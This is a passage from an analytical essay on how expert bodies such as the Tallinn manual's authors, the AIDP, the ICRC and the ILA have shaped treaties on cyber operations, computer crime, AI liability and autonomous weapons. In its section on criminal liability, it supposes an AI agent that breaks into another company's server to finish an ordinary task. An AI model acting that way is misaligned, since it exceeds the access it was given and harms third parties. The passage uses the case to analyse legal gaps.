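Another Tallinn rule has had less support from governments. Under Rule 6, a state "must" take care that nobody uses its territory for seriously harmful operations against other states. In 2015 governments at the UN adopted a similar sentence, but used "should" and placed it among the voluntary norms. Britain has since cited that choice as a sign that no binding rule exists, much as Parks once cited Sweden's failed proposals on blinding lasers. Several other governments, including those of the Netherlands and Germany, regard the duty as binding.

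The experts' influence is clearer in the terms of the debate. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* argues that the Tallinn process drove states to consider and develop the rules, and the record on sovereignty supports this. Before 2017, hardly any government had said publicly when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. Afterwards, the Dutch government explicitly endorsed the manual's Rule 4, others adopted the test of "inherently governmental functions", and Britain rejected the rule. Governments would have published positions eventually, because the UN groups asked them to in 2021. Without the manual, they would probably have answered different questions, and it would be much harder to tell where they disagree.

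## Computer crime and AI in the criminal law association's resolutions

Governments have been more willing to conclude treaties on computer crime than on their own cyber operations. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 and a UN convention of 2024 both oblige states to punish hacking, computer fraud and similar offences. The International Association of Penal Law (AIDP) adopted a resolution on computer crime in 1994 and four on AI in 2022 and 2023. It writes resolutions as models for penal codes and treaties, so its influence should be fairly easy to trace in their wording, but most of the wording on computer crime came from elsewhere.

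### How the criminal lawyers reach a text

For decades the AIDP's members voted on each resolution twice, first as a draft at a preparatory colloquium and then at the congress. Now each colloquium adopts a final text, which the congress approves without further debate. AIDP's *International Colloquia* explains that the preparatory meetings were expensive and attracted little notice. Outsiders may attend, but only members vote.

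The last stage of adopting a resolution can be quick. According to the programme in AIDP's *Traditional Criminal Law Categories and AI* (2022), the general rapporteur, Lorenzo Picotti of the University of Verona, presented the first draft resolution on AI in Siracusa on the morning of 16 September 2022, and members were due to vote that afternoon. The preparation took much longer. Twenty-two national groups had sent reports, including those of Russia and Ukraine, and Egypt's was the only one from Africa. The association has 50 national groups, according to Đurđević (2024) in *Umjetna inteligencija i kazneno pravo*, so fewer than half sent reports.

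The national reports give the AIDP a better picture of what penal codes already contain than most other expert bodies have. They also make its resolutions cautious, because a resolution based on what many codes share tends to confirm those codes.

### A court, a ban on torture and crimes on aircraft

The AIDP's best-known claim to influence concerns the International Criminal Court. De la Cuesta's *Resolutions of the Congresses of the International Association of Penal Law* (2007) shows that the association's first congress, in Brussels in July 1926, considered whether the world needed such a court. Members agreed that it did and proposed giving the role to the existing world court in The Hague. Governments did nothing until 1934, when an assassin killed the king of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister in Marseilles. France then took the matter to the League of Nations. In 1937 states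 signed a convention to create a court to try terrorists, but none ratified it. Vespasian Pella, a Romanian who had campaigned within the AIDP for an international criminal court, was rapporteur of the committee that drafted the convention.

Individual members clearly kept the idea of an international criminal court alive from one generation to the next, but it is much harder to credit the association's 1926 resolution with the treaty adopted 72 years later. AIDP's *Activities of the IAPL* records that the association met at the seat of the Nuremberg tribunal in May 1946, while the trial of the Nazi leaders was under way. When governments agreed on a permanent court in Rome in 1998, the AIDP's president, Cherif Bassiouni, chaired the drafting committee. But the negotiations had started from a draft that the International Law Commission finished in July 1994, the year after the Security Council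 set up a temporary tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

The AIDP's draft convention on torture had a more direct rival. The association submitted it to the UN in January 1978, the same month that Sweden submitted a draft with much the same aim. Negotiators worked from the Swedish text, which drew on a declaration that the General Assembly had adopted in 1975. Unlike the AIDP's draft, it had a sponsor state. States concluded the treaty in 1984.

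The AIDP has a weaker claim to have influenced the treaties on aircraft crime, another subject that involved a fairly new technology. Its 1957 Athens congress dealt with offences on board aircraft six years before governments concluded a convention on them in Tokyo. However, lawyers at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, had been working on the question since the early 1950s. The AIDP's 1974 Budapest congress took up hijacking four years after governments had adopted a treaty against it.

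### Who wrote the list of computer crimes?

The Council of Europe took up computer crime well before the AIDP did. Its expert committee worked on the subject from 1985 to 1989 and drew up a minimum list of offences and an optional one, according to the summary in the US Office of Justice Programs' *Computer-Related Crime*. In *Recommendation No. R (89) 9* (1989), the Council's ministers recommended that governments take the committee's guidelines into account when revising their laws, and asked them to report in 1993 on their progress.

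The AIDP held its preparatory colloquium in Würzburg, Germany, in October 1992 and voted on the resolution in Rio de Janeiro in September 1994. Members started with preventive measures outside criminal law, then referred legislators to the Council's two lists of offences. They urged states to consider the optional list as well, and suggested adding trafficking in stolen passwords and distributing viruses.

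| Offence | Council of Europe, 1989 | AIDP, Rio, 1994 | Budapest Convention, 2001 | UN convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | Minimum list | Refers to the Council's list | Art. 8 | Art. 13 |
| Computer forgery | Minimum list | Refers to the Council's list | Art. 7 | Art. 12 |
| Damaging data or programs | Minimum list | Refers to the Council's list | Art. 4 | Art. 9 |
| Sabotaging a system | Minimum list | Refers to the Council's list | Art. 5 | Art. 10 |
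| Unauthorised access | Minimum list | Refers to the list, wants a clearer definition | Art. 2 | Art. 7 |
| Unauthorised interception | Minimum list | Refers to the Council's list | Art. 3 | Art. 8 |
| Copying protected programs | Minimum list | Refers to the Council's list | Art. 10, on copyright generally | None |
| Altering data | Optional list | Urges states to consider it | Art. 4 | Art. 9 |
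| Computer espionage | Optional list | Urges states to consider it | No separate offence | No separate offence |
| Trafficking in passwords, distributing viruses | None | Suggests considering both | Art. 6, on tools and passwords | Art. 11 |
| Child sexual abuse images | None | None | Art. 9 | Art. 14 |

The AIDP did not supply the Budapest Convention with most of its offences. The Council of Europe's 1989 recommendation came before the AIDP's Rio resolutions, and its wording is closer to the treaty's. Its definition of computer fraud starts from the "input, alteration, erasure or suppression" of data or programs. Article 8 of the Budapest Convention has "input, alteration, deletion or suppression", and so does the UN convention. A 1986 OECD report had already used nearly the same words. The AIDP did not write its own definitions, so drafters had little to copy from Rio.

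Governments' own references also show little sign of the AIDP's influence. When the Council of Europe set up the committee to draft a convention, it told members to work in the light of its 1989 recommendation and a second one on investigations, *Recommendation No. R (95) 13* (1995). The second came a year after the AIDP's Rio congress, which had also covered procedure, but the four earlier texts that ministers recalled in it were all the Council's own. In the preamble to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, states welcomed work by the UN, the OECD, the EU and the G8 group of large economies, but did not mention the AIDP.

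The strongest evidence of the AIDP's influence on the Budapest Convention is Article 6, which requires states to punish people who make or sell tools designed mainly for hacking, or who trade in passwords, intending that someone use them for a crime. The 1989 lists contain no equivalent, while the AIDP's Rio congress had suggested something close seven years before the convention. But the United States had punished trafficking in passwords since 1986, and American officials took part in the Budapest negotiations. Police around the world were also dealing with viruses by the late 1990s. The Rio text may have helped, but the article would very probably exist without it.

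Experts wrote the first draft of this law, but governments had appointed them, and they worked inside an organisation that could convene a treaty negotiation. The organisation could also ask governments to report what they had done with the list, which no private association can do. The two groups overlapped. Ulrich Sieber, the German professor who organised the Würzburg colloquium, also advised the OECD and the Council of Europe on computer crime, and a Dutch professor, Henrik Kaspersen, wrote the report recommending a convention and then chaired the committee that drafted it. The Würzburg draft had some use outside the association, because the UN secretariat drew on it for a 1994 manual on computer crime, which offers officials non-binding guidance.

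### The second Rio congress and the UN convention

According to its list of congresses, the AIDP returned to Rio in 2014 and devoted all four sections of the congress to the "information society". The sections covered general criminal law, particular offences, procedure and international criminal law. The Budapest Convention had already been in force for ten years, but a UN treaty was still to come, so the 2014 resolutions were early enough to have shaped the UN treaty.

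Russia, which has never joined the Budapest Convention, circulated a draft UN cybercrime convention in 2017, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted to begin work on a treaty. Negotiators finished the text in August 2024, and the Assembly adopted it on 24 December. More than 70 states signed in late October 2025, most of them at a ceremony in Hanoi. The convention will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, but at the end of 2025 it was still far short of forty.

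The core offences follow the Budapest Convention almost article by article. Two offences that the Budapest Convention lacks are grooming children online and spreading intimate images without consent. Governments had a model for the first in the Council of Europe's 2007 convention on the sexual abuse of children, and many had recently passed laws against the second. All of these offences can be explained without an AIDP resolution. The most contested parts of the negotiation were the human rights safeguards and the range of crimes for which states must share electronic evidence, and diplomats settled both between blocs of states.

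By the time it turned to AI, the AIDP was borrowing from the treaties, using the Budapest Convention as its starting point for deciding which new offences legislators needed.

### Punishing someone for what an AI system did

The International Association of Penal Law (AIDP) chose AI as its next theme in 2019. In its brief for the congress, it asked whether the law should put AI in an existing category, such as legal entities, children, child soldiers, weapons or animals, or create a new one. The answers came from colloquia in Siracusa in September 2022 and, in 2023, in Buenos Aires in March, Bucharest in June and Opatija, Croatia, in December. The resolutions (AIDP, 2024) appeared together in a Croatian law journal, and the translators disclosed using ChatGPT. The association's volume *Artificial Intelligence and criminal justice* contains the resolutions in three languages.

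Đurđević, who presented the synthesis of the four texts in Paris, believes that scholarship should always come before legal rules and that the AIDP laid that groundwork for AI. But the Siracusa preamble shows that official bodies had again started work before the association. It cites 2019 ethics guidelines from an EU expert group, a 2020 Council of Europe study on a possible treaty on AI and criminal law, and the European Commission's proposal for an AI regulation.

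In Siracusa, members rejected making AI systems legal persons that courts could convict. They argued that such systems lack consciousness and cannot adapt to extraordinary or unexpected situations, and that punishing something with no sense of its own past or future would deter nothing. The point about adapting has become less convincing since the vote, which took place ten weeks before the release of ChatGPT, but the rest of the argument does not depend on how capable the systems are.

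Responsibility therefore falls on the people and companies behind the system, starting with its owner and whoever decided how to use it. Assigning responsibility is easy when someone uses AI as a tool for a crime, but hard when a lawful system causes harm that nobody intended, because a court can normally convict someone of negligence only if they could have foreseen the harm, and a learning system's behaviour is partly unpredictable.

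Members dealt with this by placing the fault earlier. A company may not be able to foresee what its system will do on a given day, but it can know that the system will sometimes do unforeseeable things. It then has a duty to set up supervision and safeguards, keep them up to date, and even stop the activity when warning signs appear. A company that neglects this duty is at fault for the way it is organised. Under the resolution, courts could convict it without finding an individual culprit, provided that the act was objectively a crime and was done in the company's interest. Members did not want strict liability, which would punish careful companies too.

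The Siracusa model would close a gap in the Budapest Convention. Suppose a company gives an AI agent an ordinary task, and the agent breaks into another firm's server to complete it. Article 2 makes unauthorised access a crime only if it is intentional, and nobody at the company intended it. Article 12 covers companies whose managers failed to supervise, but only where a natural person under the company's authority committed the offence, and the agent is not a natural person. A state that had fully implemented the convention might therefore have nobody to prosecute. Under the Siracusa model, it could prosecute the company if its legislature also decided that an intrusion by an agent counts as the forbidden act.

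### Few new crimes, and one about losing control

In Bucharest the members told legislators not to create a crime, or impose a heavier sentence, merely because the offender had used AI, and to use criminal law only when other rules had failed. They thought existing offences were generally enough to deal with killing, injury and online fraud committed with AI. Attacks on AI systems would often fall under the Budapest Convention, because an AI system is also a computer system. Making an AI tool for hacking could fall under Article 6, on misuse of devices. The members recommended checking whether the law covers sexual deepfakes, and accepted new disinformation offences only where these protect basic democratic interests without endangering free speech.

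Members were bolder about developers, suggesting that states consider punishing serious breaches of safety duties at the design stage, even if nobody has been hurt, because automation moves the decisive human choices to that stage, long before any harm occurs. But they wanted legislators to look first at how self-regulation and administrative rules develop. Together, the Siracusa and Bucharest texts leave regulators to define those safety duties, and without those definitions a criminal court would have little to enforce.

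Paragraph 22 of the Bucharest resolution comes closest to addressing advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the strongest of 2026. Members recalled that advances in genetics had led states to criminalise genetic manipulation capable of mass destruction. They thought technology might soon make it necessary to criminalise creating, developing or using highly destructive AI tools, such as autonomous weapons, drones and robots, especially if humans lost control of them.

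That is a single paragraph about machines that destroy things physically. The preamble mentions large language models and the need for safety protocols, but the resolution has no rules on testing general-purpose models before release, securing them against theft or halting their development. Members also thought it too early to say whether the safety and reliability of AI needed criminal protection as an interest in its own right. The examples in the questionnaire for Siracusa help explain the narrow focus. Picotti, in *Traditional Criminal Law Categories and AI*, had mentioned self-driving cars, weapon systems, robots and software for medical diagnosis. Fault in organisation would fit the developer of an advanced model quite well, but nobody at the colloquia worked out how to apply it.

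### Police software, evidence and weapons

The Buenos Aires resolution is the most demanding of the four. Members wanted states to ban remote biometric identification in public places, AI risk scores in sentencing or pre-trial detention, and evidence from any system that is not fully explainable. Defendants would be entitled to the source code and training data behind a probability used against them, even if that exposed trade secrets, and the state would help pay for an expert.

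Paragraph 3 would let police use only fully transparent systems, which would exclude those based on deep learning. The preamble describes deep learning as a "black box" that not even specialists can fully explain, and gives facial recognition as an example of a technology that relies on it. Yet paragraph 12 allows facial recognition in a specific investigation if the law provides for it, and members did not reconcile the two paragraphs. The EU had its own draft before the colloquium met, and its 2024 AI regulation is less strict. It restricts live facial recognition by police in public places but keeps exceptions, for instance to search for missing people or prevent a terrorist attack.

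The Opatija resolution deals with autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Its definition of these weapons comes from a 2016 ICRC paper. Members called for a binding international ban on designing, making or using such weapons without meaningful human control, and encouraged states to open negotiations at the UN, where governments were already discussing the subject.

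The call for a ban is in the preamble, however, and the eighteen numbered resolutions mostly assume that states will use the weapons. Several adapt the Buenos Aires paragraphs on police software, sometimes almost word for word. They require fully explainable systems, independent testing, staff training and human supervision of the algorithms. As a result, soldiers must learn about the dangers these weapons pose to human rights, but the resolutions give much less attention to the law of armed conflict, which soldiers would mainly have to apply. A summary in the University of Wrocław's *Polish Report on International Criminal Law & Autonomous Weapon Systems*, where three of the Polish rapporteurs presented their work, lists human supervision, penal laws and cooperation with the military among the key points but omits the ban.

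The criminal law provisions are more original. Companies that design or make a weapon would be criminally liable if a malfunction caused by their fault or negligence violated human rights. States would have to provide for commanders' responsibility, apply their laws to weapons they use abroad, share evidence and extradite suspects. A government could enact most of this without waiting for a treaty.

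### Uptake so far

The Paris congress formally adopted the four texts on behalf of the AIDP in June 2024 (Picotti, 2024). The association had good access to officials. The AIDP's *Program* (2024) lists the French justice minister and Kristian Bartholin, the secretary of the Council of Europe's committee on AI, among the speakers. One session covered France's experiment with AI analysis of security camera footage for the Paris Olympics, which opened four weeks later.

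No government appears to have enacted or cited the resolutions since then. Legislators who want a text on AI crime also have alternatives with official backing. EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU programme that supports countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, produced the *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* as a guide to classifying AI offences in their criminal codes. *Informe técnico legislativo sobre tipificación de delitos*, by Reina Tortosa, Breyne and colleagues, examines the law of nine countries for a forum of the heads of Central American and Caribbean legislatures. Both projects aim to classify crimes committed with AI, whereas the AIDP had advised legislators to add as few offences as possible.

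The Council of Europe is also working on the subject again. Its working group on AI and criminal law asked governments how they handle criminal liability for AI, and the *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire* (2025) contains their replies. The Siracusa rule on companies could still make it into a treaty through this group, particularly if the group includes lawyers who voted for the rule.

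## Autonomous weapons: does the laser precedent carry over?

The AIDP took its definition of autonomous weapons from the ICRC, which first raised concerns about them in 2011. The ICRC has since followed much the same course as it did with blinding lasers, moving from expert meetings to proposals for the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to draft an instrument over the next two years, but they did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

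### Weapons that choose their own targets

In its position of 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that matches a stored "target profile", such as the heat and shape of a type of vehicle. The user does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

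An autonomous weapon need not use AI. Landmines are crude examples, and some warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A drone whose pilot picks the target doesn't qualify. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also excludes weapons that lock on to a target someone has already chosen, and software that advises people on what to attack.

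Before 2021 the ICRC had asked for limits without saying whether they should be law or policy. In 2021 it called for binding rules, including two prohibitions. The first would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander who cannot anticipate what will set off a weapon cannot direct it at a military objective, as the law already requires. This prohibition would most obviously apply to systems that rely on machine learning. The second would cover weapons designed or used to target people. A soldier may surrender or fall wounded after someone has switched the weapon on, and sensors are bad at detecting this. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to software making decisions about killing.

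It would allow the remaining autonomous weapons, with restrictions. They could attack only things that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and not a house or truck that soldiers are using. Governments would limit how long, how widely and on what scale the weapons operated, and keep them away from civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off.

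Some supporters of autonomous weapons think machines will obey the law of war better than soldiers do. The ICRC replies that people remain responsible for the attack either way, so the right comparison is between people attacking targets they have chosen and people attacking targets they have not. That is a good answer on responsibility, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons would kill more civilians. The ICRC has no evidence here as solid as its casualty figures in the laser debate.

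### Thirteen years in Geneva

The CCW parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Informal meetings in 2014–16 led to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations. They agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, but the 2021 review conference did not open treaty negotiations.

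In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on governments to conclude binding rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on the subject, including one in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, but it has not opened treaty negotiations.

In 2023 the CCW parties got around their disagreement by telling their Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let delegates draft rules without first deciding whether they were writing a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it over two and a half years and 30 days of formal meetings. Some governments wanted a different starting point. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*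 includes draft articles from Australia, Canada, Japan and others.

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the chair's text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that 128 countries had agreed to it (AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

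Reaching consensus took concessions. Days later, at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* also records that Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was optimistic, describing the text as less substantial than the discussions but good enough to start negotiating from.

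The review conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia argued that existing law was enough, and either could block a negotiating mandate under the consensus rule. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that delegates instead told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding its legal force until the drafting is done.

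*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the outcome "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are fair, because the group had only been listing elements and now has to write an instrument, but the date in the joint appeal has passed without a treaty or even an agreement to negotiate one.

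A lack of support is unlikely to explain the delay in adopting a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ban on blinding lasers had 25 supporters nine months before governments adopted it, while the autonomous weapons treaty has seven sponsor states, nearly a hundred sympathetic governments, a large campaign and the ICRC behind it.

### How much of the ICRC's text survived

The table compares the ICRC's 2021 recommendations with the elements that governments agreed on in September 2026, as In den Bosch presented them to the preparatory meeting.

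| ICRC, 2021 | Agreed elements, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition: selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | A common characterisation of the weapons; the December 2025 draft had "identify, select, and engage" |
| Ban unpredictable weapons | No separate ban mentioned, but people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |
| Ban weapons that target people | Not mentioned |
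| Attack only objects that are military by nature | Not mentioned |
| Limit duration, area and scale | No specific limits mentioned, only measures for exercising human control |
| Use only where no civilians are present | Not mentioned |
| Human supervision, intervention and deactivation | Control and human judgement required |

The elements also affirm that humanitarian law applies, and they cover risk reduction and accountability. A week before the group finished, the ICRC (2026) asked governments to add the ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, but the chair's account of the result includes neither.

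Governments can reconcile most of what remains of the ICRC's programme with their present practice. Even the requirement of human control may add little. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not lead to a binding instrument. Other governments read the same words as the core of a future treaty. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, a blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, seems to refer to this kind of difficulty in its subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?"

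There is good evidence that the ICRC influenced the drafting, but less evidence that it shaped the definition. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That resembles the ICRC's definition, but it also resembles the Pentagon's, which dates from a 2012 directive and covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's 2026 paper uses nearly the same phrase as the Pentagon. As with Protocol IV, the wording may have come from American officials.

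Because of the extra verb, a weapon has to do three things by itself to meet the draft's definition, but only two to meet the ICRC's. A government could then argue that its weapon falls outside the rules because a person had identified the target.

The limits on use are better evidence of the ICRC's influence. In 2021 the ICRC recommended limits on the "duration, geographical scope and scale of use". The expert group's 2023 report advised states to limit the "duration, geographical scope, and scale" of a weapon's operation. The matching order of the three terms is unlikely to be chance, although governments may have picked up these ideas from the ICRC's earlier work with the Stockholm institute SIPRI. The group's version is weaker, because states need only apply the limits "when necessary".

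In November 2025, a group of states told the other parties that the text had benefitted from the "expert insights" of the ICRC and campaigning organisations (*CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5* (2025)). Two months earlier, delegates had spent part of a session on wording that the ICRC suggested (Varella (2025), *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). So the ICRC shaped the text that governments are working from, but it has not so far persuaded them to accept the parts that would require them to give up a weapon.

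### Two readings of 1995

*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, argued that Protocol IV shows governments can prohibit a weapon before armies depend on it. It held that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons both offend the public conscience and threaten to spread quickly. It acknowledged that lasers would not have changed warfare much, while autonomous weapons might, and concluded that this made a ban on autonomous weapons more pressing.

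Crootof disagrees on this point. A weapon's importance is a reason to want a ban, but it also makes governments less willing to accept one. She had identified eight traits that successful bans share, and the law-of-war scholar Sean Watts had separately found seven factors that make a weapon easier to regulate. She combined the two overlapping lists into twelve conditions that favour a ban. The table applies them to both weapons, mostly following her reasoning.

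| Condition favouring a ban | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Partly: useful, but not uniquely so | No: some do what people are too slow or too vulnerable to do |
| Other means serve the same purpose | Yes | Often not |
| It is familiar and well understood | Effects understood | No |
| States have regulated it or something similar | No | No, in her view |
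| It is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | Yes | No |
| Armies have not integrated it | Yes | No |
| It causes superfluous injury | Yes | Not necessarily |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No | Not necessarily |
| It is notorious enough to rouse campaigners | Yes | Yes |
| States are committed to regulation | Yes, by late 1995 | Few of those developing it |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | No |
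| Others can detect violations | With difficulty | With great difficulty |

Crootof found that, of the factors she considered, only the campaigning against autonomous weapons clearly favoured a ban. She thought these weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states had failed to ban, than with blinding lasers. She still expected states to regulate them, and favoured a framework treaty with separate protocols.

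In their 2021 article, *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the issue, participants and institutions in the campaign against autonomous weapons with those in the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. They thought the campaign was unlikely to succeed because its organisers had modelled it on those earlier victories. A laser or a mine is an object that one can photograph and put on a list, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Rosert and Sauer suggested that campaigners ask for a positive duty to keep people in control. They also suggested relying more on human dignity than on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which might stop being true as machines improve. Finally, they wanted campaigners to reconsider their choice of forum.

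Diplomacy has moved some way in that direction. The ICRC's 2021 position replaced the demand for a general ban with two bans and a set of restrictions. Paul Scharre, an American specialist on these weapons, accurately predicted in Defense One (2021) that many states would follow the ICRC's lead and that debate would then turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable".

It also weakens part of Crootof's case, which addressed a ban on the whole category. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would meet more of her conditions. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no such weapons in use apart from mines, so armies would have had little to give up. Most states have already banned anti-personnel mines, which is a precedent of sorts. Armies also had an alternative in the remote-controlled sentry guns at some borders, which could pick out a person but waited for an operator's permission to fire.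 The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that lock on to a chosen target, so a drone pilot could still select a soldier and let the drone finish the attack after losing contact.

Two problems remain. The ICRC itself pointed out that turning a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one may take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine, so an inspector could examine a sentry gun and learn very little about whether it would be used autonomously. Enemies can also jam the link between a weapon and its operator, which is one of the main reasons militaries want weapons that work without that link.

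### Three weapons banned early

In its 2026 paper, the ICRC cites two treaties that stopped a weapon before armies had used it widely: the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on exploding bullets and the laser protocol of 1995. It attributes full compliance with both to nobody having fielded the weapons. A third case, however, makes the record look much less encouraging.

In 1868 the Russian government had a bullet that exploded on hitting a human body. It did not want to use the bullet or face an enemy who did, so it invited other governments to renounce it. They agreed not to fire explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Armies could still kill soldiers with ordinary bullets and destroy equipment with shells, so they gave up very little. Airmen nevertheless fired small explosive rounds at enemy aircraft in the First World War, and the jurists at The Hague accepted the practice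 in 1923. The ICRC now describes the surviving customary rule more narrowly, as a ban on using bullets that explode inside the human body against people.

Governments meeting at The Hague in 1899 renounced projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. The United States refused to join, partly because its delegate did not see why gas was crueller than other ways of killing. Hardly anyone knew whether such shells would work. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and argued that cylinders were not projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells.

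These cases and landmines help show which of the twelve conditions matter. Detecting violations cannot be essential, because Protocol IV has no inspections. A ban is also possible after armies have acquired the weapon, since most governments banned anti-personnel mines while they had stockpiles of them. But the main military powers stayed out of the mine ban, and the ICRC admits that they are reluctant to give up such weapons before their potential adversaries do.

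The best explanation for why the major powers have joined and mostly kept some weapons bans is that they could do without the weapons, which either added little or had substitutes. This was true in 1868 and 1995, but in 1899 it was true only until armies found a use for gas. Narrow wording also helps governments agree to a ban, but it makes the ban easier to evade.

The same explanation fits what happened in Geneva, where governments kept the clauses on human judgement and dropped those that would have ruled out particular weapons or targets. The consensus rule generally produces weak texts, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the CCW adopted the laser ban under the same rule after the United States changed its position.

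A weapon's value is not fixed, however, and few senior officers defended laser rifles once the Pentagon reviewed them. A similar review of autonomous weapons that target people is possible but seems less likely to end the same way. The ICRC itself now calls the use of weapons with increasingly autonomous modes a fact of contemporary conflicts, and Russian diplomats openly describe the advantages of such weapons.

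### What the talks would have to produce

The expert group is supposed to produce a text by the end of 2028 and recommend what legal force it should have. Three possible results would bear on the dispute in different ways.

A binding protocol that the United States and Russia did not block, with at least one prohibition that goes beyond existing law, would be strong evidence for Human Rights Watch's position. The clearest example of such a prohibition is a ban on targeting people. Its adoption would also be strong evidence of the ICRC's influence, since the ban has been the ICRC's distinctive demand since 2021 and the major powers have shown no wish to write it themselves. A rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would be almost as strong evidence.

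A non-binding framework would support Crootof's doubts about the precedent. So would a protocol that only restated the law of war and told states to exercise appropriate judgement, since that is roughly the regulation without prohibition she expected. The ICRC could still correctly say that a treaty existed and used the ICRC's vocabulary.

Supporters might also give up on consensus and negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, and most of its members have already voted for resolutions on the subject. Such a treaty could include the ICRC's two bans in full. It would show that expert proposals can lead to a treaty that the major powers oppose, but its precedent would be the mine ban rather than the laser ban, which worked because the government with the most advanced laser programme gave that programme up.

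## Could expert bodies shape a treaty on advanced AI?

The governments negotiating over autonomous weapons have a draft text and a forum for discussing it. For advanced AI, there are several forums but no shared draft, and none of the lawyers' associations appears to have adopted a resolution on how to control such systems. The most detailed draft treaty comes from AI safety researchers.

### What the lawyers are working on

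The International Law Association (ILA) committee on AI and technology law is the expert body best placed to draft a text on advanced AI. The ILA's Executive Council approved the committee on 18 May 2025 and gave it four years to produce "actionable guidelines and model instruments", according to the Centre for International Law's *ILA Executive Council approves new ILA Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The chair, Jon Truby, is a researcher at that centre, which is part of the National University of Singapore. Five sub-committees cover global norms, cross-border accountability, particular sectors, human rights, and sustainable and ethical development. None is specifically about controlling advanced AI, though the first two could take it up.

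The committee seems to have adopted no text so far. It expected to hold its first meeting at the ILA's Vienna conference in August 2026. The International Law Association's *82nd Biennial International Law Conference Vienna 2026* lists 18 committees and two study groups under headings for reports and resolutions, but not the AI committee. According to the programme in the Centre for International Law's *ILA Biennial Conference 2026 Vienna*, each sub-committee had ten minutes on 18 August to present its work and plans, and a closed session followed the next morning.

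Some members know from experience how governments write treaties. Zoltán Turbék, a former Hungarian diplomat, contributed to work on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Cecilia Silberberg, who leads one of the committee's small drafting teams, is a serving Argentine diplomat. But the committee may not be aiming for a treaty. According to the Centre for International Law, it presented its work on model laws, guidelines and shared principles at a UN forum in July. A government can adopt a model law through its national legislature without negotiating with other governments.

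The International Bar Association, which brings together 190 bar associations and law societies, launched an AI institute on 8 June 2026. Its *IBA launches its Artificial Intelligence Institute to advance responsible AI governance* (2026) offers legal expertise to existing forums and support for "the shaping of future AI governance frameworks", but doesn't mention drafting a treaty. The association had earlier endorsed the Council of Europe's convention, according to the Global Legal Post's *IBA launches Artificial Intelligence Institute to focus on responsible AI governance*. The institute's first director, Farzana Dudhwala, came from Meta, where she led work on safety policy for advanced models. Her background is useful because few treaty lawyers know how a developer tests its systems, but a government that distrusts the industry could distrust the institute's proposals because of it.

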